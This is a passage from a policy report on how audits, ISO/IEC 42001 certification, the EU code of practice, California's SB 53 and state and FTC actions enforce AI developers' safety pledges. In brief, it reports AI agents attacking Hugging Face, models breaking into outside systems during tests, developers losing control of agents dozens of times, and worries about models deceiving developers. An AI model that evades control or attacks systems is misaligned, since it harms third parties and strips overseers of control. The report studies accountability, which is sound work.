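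Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The improvement did not come from hiring more honest people, because auditors who worked under both sets of rules in the same year reported more honestly under the new ones. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants normally differ), and the dirtiest plants made most of the reduction. They had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

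The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped separately, but not from random assignment. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. They surveyed pollution in all the plants only once, about six months after the last audit, which is too soon to tell whether the plants would stay cleaner if the old rules came back.

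The Gujarat experiment provides some of the strongest evidence on how to design an audit, because it assigned plants to the new rules at random. Unlike the certifiers of Responsible Care members, the auditors in Gujarat measured pollution directly, and a bad result could close the plant. Honest auditing would probably achieve less without direct measurement and the threat of closure.

The companies that signed the 2026 White House accord are to hire their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. They could instead pay into a common fund that assigns an auditor to each company and hires a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests. Repeating a test should be easier for an AI model than for chimney smoke, because a developer can store the exact version of the model that the first auditor tested. Finding enough auditors would be harder, because few people outside the developers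 can run demanding tests for dangerous capabilities, and many of them have worked for one developer or hope to work for another.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and AI developers

In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. It has the same basic structure as ISO 14001. A company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, monitor its work, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, documentation and suppliers, and the company may leave some out if it explains why.

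Certification normally has two stages. The auditor first reads the documents to see whether the required policies and assessments exist, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow them. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal. Companies choose and pay the certifying body, as they do for ISO 14001.

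Several large companies have announced certificates, and each company decides which part of its business the auditor will examine.

| Company | Announced | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | November 2024 | Four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | Its AI management system |
| Microsoft | 2025 | Products including Microsoft 365 Copilot |

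What a certificate shows depends on its scope. Amazon's Bedrock, for example, lets customers use models from many other companies, including Anthropic. A certificate for Bedrock concerns how Amazon runs the service, and gives customers little reason to believe that those companies trained or tested their models carefully.

Under the standard, the auditor can check that the company has a procedure for assessing risks from dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and can look at examples of its use. A company with a weak procedure can pass if its staff follow it. The standard does not require the auditor to test any model for these capabilities, and it sets no threshold for them. The certificate does not mean that a particular model is safe to release.

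An audit like this might miss some of the failures of Calder AI, the invented developer that broke its testing promise on all three releases. An auditor who sampled the first release would find that Calder tested the model a month late. An auditor who sampled the second would catch the failure only by noticing that the test used an earlier version of the model. The third might look compliant, because managers had classed it as a minor update, and Calder's own rules could exempt minor updates. Even if the auditor found all three failures, Calder would normally get time to correct its procedures and could keep its certificate and leave its models on the market.

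Annual audits still have some value. An auditor who asks for the test records of recent releases gives staff a reason to keep them, and people who write down each decision may make fewer careless ones. The hospital evidence suggests that such routines can last. A small developer with no safety procedures would probably gain the most from the standard, while a leading developer may already do much of what it requires.

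Anthropic's record shows that a certificate guarantees little about individual failures. The company announced its certificate in January 2025. In 2026, well within the three years that a certificate normally lasts, its models broke into outside systems during tests, which the company blamed partly on weak operational security. The tests may have been outside the scope of the audit, and there could have been more incidents without the certified procedures.

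It is too early to know whether certified AI developers keep up their practices through a full cycle, since the standard is only three years old. Hardly any certificate has come up for renewal, so nobody can yet repeat the Abu Dhabi research, which took eight years to cover three surveys. To compare certified developers with others, researchers would also need the same safety figures from both groups, as they had for pollution from American plants.

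Certifying bodies could start recording now, for every model release, the date, whether the developer completed all its promised tests beforehand, and the time until the next audit. If developers completed the tests for nine out of ten releases in the three months before an audit but only six out of ten in the three months after, the certifying body would have good reason to suspect that they were preparing for audits. It could then ask for the records of every release instead of a sample.

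## Legal duties that replace or repeat the pledges

A developer can let a certificate lapse or stop answering a survey, but it can't opt out of the law where it wants to sell its models. Since 2025, the European Union and several American states have turned parts of the Seoul promise into legal duties. American regulators are also investigating whether developers' safety claims were deceptive, which could make even voluntary promises enforceable. These laws and investigations are recent, so there is much more evidence about what developers must do than about whether they comply.

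### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

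Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all three chapters that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds all of these companies. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while Meta has to show it another way.

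The safety chapter covers much of what companies promised in Seoul, as well as what happens after they write a framework. According to Zhu, signatories must assess their framework at least every twelve months. They must record how and why each update changed the framework in a changelog, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Mistral, which missed the Seoul deadline, thus accepted a similar duty a few months later for any model powerful enough to be covered. The public may learn less than the AI Office, because the code often lets companies publish only a summary or nothing at all.

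Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers don't expire, so a developer that stops assessing its models in 2028 faces the same penalties as one that never started. The Commission has had them for only a few months, and its cases against large technology companies often take years, so it is too early to judge it by its fines.

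### SB 53 and the laws that followed it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations. This probably excludes several of the eight companies that missed the Seoul deadline, because they train smaller models.

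Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* says a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside testers and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

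SB 53 also sets a deadline for safety reports on individual models, which the White House and Seoul promises did not. A large developer must publish the results of its risk assessments by the time it makes a new or substantially modified model available to outsiders. If SB 53 had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google might not have been able to excuse its 22-day delay by calling the first version "experimental".

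California law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report dangers.

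| | Seoul promise | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish by February 2025 | Give to the AI Office | Publish and follow |
| Regular review | No interval | At least every 12 months | At least once a year |
| After a change | Publish the reasons | Changelog, with the update to the AI Office in five business days | New text and justification within 30 days |
| Largest fine | None | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

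California's attorney general can seek the $1 million penalty if a company fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about compliance, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. In the earlier model of a single developer, the safety tests had a net cost of $3 million a quarter. A $1 million fine would not make that developer run the tests, even if the state were certain to catch it skipping them. But if it skipped ten tests and the state treated each as a separate violation, the fine could reach $10 million, and a 30% chance of paying that would be enough to make it test. How courts count violations may therefore matter more than the maximum fine for each one.

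New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, which could fill a gap in California's law. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had included third-party audits in an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, and SB 53 passed without them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

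### The first alleged breach of SB 53

The first public test of the duty to follow a framework came within six weeks of the duty taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California law.

The dispute was about safeguards against the model itself, such as measures to stop it from deceiving its developers. The Midas Project thought the framework required these for any model rated High for cybersecurity, while OpenAI thought it required them only if the model could also act independently for long periods. According to Fortune, OpenAI said that it had complied with the law and that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and the state would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

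Before 2026, a disagreement like this would have been about OpenAI's reputation, but now a court might have to decide what the framework means. However, OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence and used the ambiguity in its defence. California does not appear to have brought any cases under SB 53, including over this release.

### When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

Consumer protection law offers a way to enforce promises that no AI law covers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company if what it says or omits is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. The FTC doesn't need to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

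Deception law works best on specific promises, and many of the pledges since 2023 are vague. If a developer tells customers that it checks before release whether each model could help someone make biological weapons, but its records show that it skipped two, the claim is false, and a business choosing between developers might have relied on it. If the developer had said only that it "aims to prioritise safety", the FTC would have little to disprove.

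A settlement with a regulator can turn a company's promise into a continuing legal duty. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises. The settlement barred the company from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required independent assessments every two years for 20 years. The order evidently didn't guarantee good behaviour, but it gave the FTC grounds to seek a penalty, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the order.

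The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but did not say whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long. They cover security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, and the agency plans to make executives testify, according to an unnamed source cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). To build a deception case, the agency would compare the marketing with the incident records. The subpoenas are its latest publicly known step.

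The investigation could end without charges. Curi notes that the FTC's chairman also co-chairs President Trump's task force on advanced AI, and the same administration negotiated the voluntary accord with these companies. These ties might make the agency more determined to enforce their pledges or more willing to settle for further promises.

### The states' cases against OpenAI

State governments have gone further by suing OpenAI. Florida's Department of Legal Affairs filed a complaint in June 2026 that treats misrepresentations about ChatGPT as a deceptive trade practice. At least eight more states sued in October. They mostly allege harm to children and other users, but also claim that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT had been adequately tested for safety, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children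 into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

California's case, filed on 16 November, is more directly about safety commitments. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public with its promises about safety and security. The complaint centres on the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which about 700 OpenAI agents took part.

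The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in tests, although it had made only 27 of these cases public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI may have had a reasonable rule for which incidents to publish, and not all of them were cyberattacks. Even so, the gap shows that an official investigation can uncover unpublished incidents, while the outsiders who score published documents have no power to demand a list of them.

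OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit singled out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The first point is relevant to whether OpenAI was unusually careless, but not to whether its public statements were accurate. The reports are a better answer, though they mostly cover what the company did after the attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

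Bonta's two claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Press accounts of the complaint mention no claim under SB 53, even though that law was in force in July. This may be because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although other parts of the definition might apply. The older laws also let the state ask a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take away profits from the alleged misconduct.

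Those orders could matter far more than the fines. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two named defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the fines would total only $400,000, though a court could count the violations differently.

Bonta also had an earlier promise from OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, his office announced that it had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). A company has more reason to keep a promise to an official who can sue it than a pledge signed at a summit. But "prioritized" is vague, and the July attack came nine months after the announcement.

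### What the laws have changed so far

The clearest effect of legal duties is on what companies write. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Zhu finds that one of the framework's clauses follows the law's wording almost exactly and adds a promise to publish a changelog.

Frameworks also grew faster once the law was in force. Zhu traced twelve revisions that added 173 commitments in total, 121 of them in the six revisions from 2026. Meta added 57 of these, but even without Meta, the 2026 revisions added an average of 13 commitments, compared with nine in the earlier ones. Companies may have been preparing for several laws at once, or responding to more capable models.

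Longer frameworks did not come with clearer accounts of what had changed. Zhu compared revisions from before and after 1 January 2026.

| | Before SB 53 took effect | After |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes that the company did not fully announce | 60% | 67% |
| Material changes that the company did not mention at all | 23% | 35% |
| Weakenings, as a share of changes to existing commitments | 78% | 72% |

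The first two rows exclude xAI, which published no account of its changes, so they cover only three revisions before the date and five after it. The third row includes xAI and covers six revisions before and six after. Zhu rightly draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions.

The share of changes not fully announced rose from 60% to 67%, mostly because different companies revised their frameworks in each period. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind revised theirs in both. Anthropic's share rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The small drop in weakenings is just as uncertain. The figures are good evidence that SB 53 has not stopped companies from weakening their frameworks or making changes without fully announcing them, but they can't show whether it made things slightly better or worse.

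These laws may also reveal little about which promises a company has loosened. SB 53 requires a company to justify a modification, but the company can give a persuasive general reason without listing every promise it loosened. The EU code's changelog has to explain how the framework changed, but a line such as "we made our safeguards more flexible" might be enough. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 of its policy to 3.1, its marked-up copy showed all five material changes, but its written summaries did not fully announce two of them.

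The EU code may have made companies more open in general. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher than those that had not. But the signatories included IBM and Writer, which already had commercial reasons to be open. The code was also only a few months old at the time.

None of these figures measures whether companies run the tests they promise. The attack on Hugging Face came almost seven months after SB 53 took effect, so the law did not prevent a serious failure at one of the companies it was written to regulate, though it may have prevented others that nobody knows about.

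### Whether the law rewards vagueness

When the law requires a company to follow its own framework, a company that promises less can be punished for less. Calder AI, the invented developer that broke its testing promise on three releases, could owe up to $3 million under SB 53 if each failure counted as a violation. The next year, its lawyers might change the promise to "appropriate testing at a suitable stage of release". Calder could publish the change with a justification within 30 days and then carry on as before, quite possibly within the law.

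There is some evidence that developers write this way. Several recent revisions removed numbers from thresholds, and OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex relied partly on ambiguous wording. Anthropic dropped its main pause pledge less than two months after SB 53 took effect, although it gave other reasons. But developers were already loosening their commitments before the law, and the share of changes that weakened them did not rise afterwards.

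SB 53 lists subjects that every framework must cover. A company can't leave out thresholds or internal use altogether, but the law largely lets it decide how strict to be. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk, so keeping a strict promise in the framework without following it could violate the law.

European law protects better against weakened pledges. The code requires signatories to define levels of risk in measurable terms, and the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever they promise in their own frameworks. If Calder weakened its testing promise, the Commission could still ask whether its testing was adequate. However, officials would need to know what adequate testing looks like, and even the developers disagree about that.

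If a company keeps its ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and its narrower ones in a separate legal document, readers may assume that the law enforces both. Changes can also be hard to trace across the documents. Zhu found that Anthropic had moved its commitments on security audits from its main policy to its compliance framework, without connecting the two in its account of the change. It had also withdrawn the first three versions of the compliance framework, leaving only a changelog that outsiders can't check against the old texts.

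### Laws that may not last or may not bite

Laws may not last either. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aims to replace state AI rules with a single national policy and discourages states from passing more. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could override SB 53, or a court could strike it down. Illinois' audit requirement is especially vulnerable because the first audit isn't due until 2028, which gives opponents time to weaken it.

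Having several laws gives some protection against losing one. If Congress blocked California's SB 53, the European duties would remain, and a developer that already writes a yearly review for the EU would avoid little work by dropping it elsewhere. States might also keep their general consumer protection laws, which California Attorney General Rob Bonta is using now, although a broad federal law could restrict those too.

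In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU code, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have spared companies some duplicate paperwork, but California would have had to rely on other authorities to notice if a company later stopped doing the work. SB 53 instead makes each large developer answerable to California for following its own safety framework.

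Enforcement is the larger uncertainty. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that California Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". His office also says it is monitoring the industry's compliance with state laws (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The lawsuit against OpenAI shows that the office is willing to sue one of the state's most valuable companies.

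But that lawsuit followed an attack that made headlines around the world. A developer that quietly skips a test usually harms nobody, and California would probably hear of it only from an employee. Until auditors begin to check the records every year, the whistleblower protections in SB 53 may therefore do more than its fines to maintain routine compliance.
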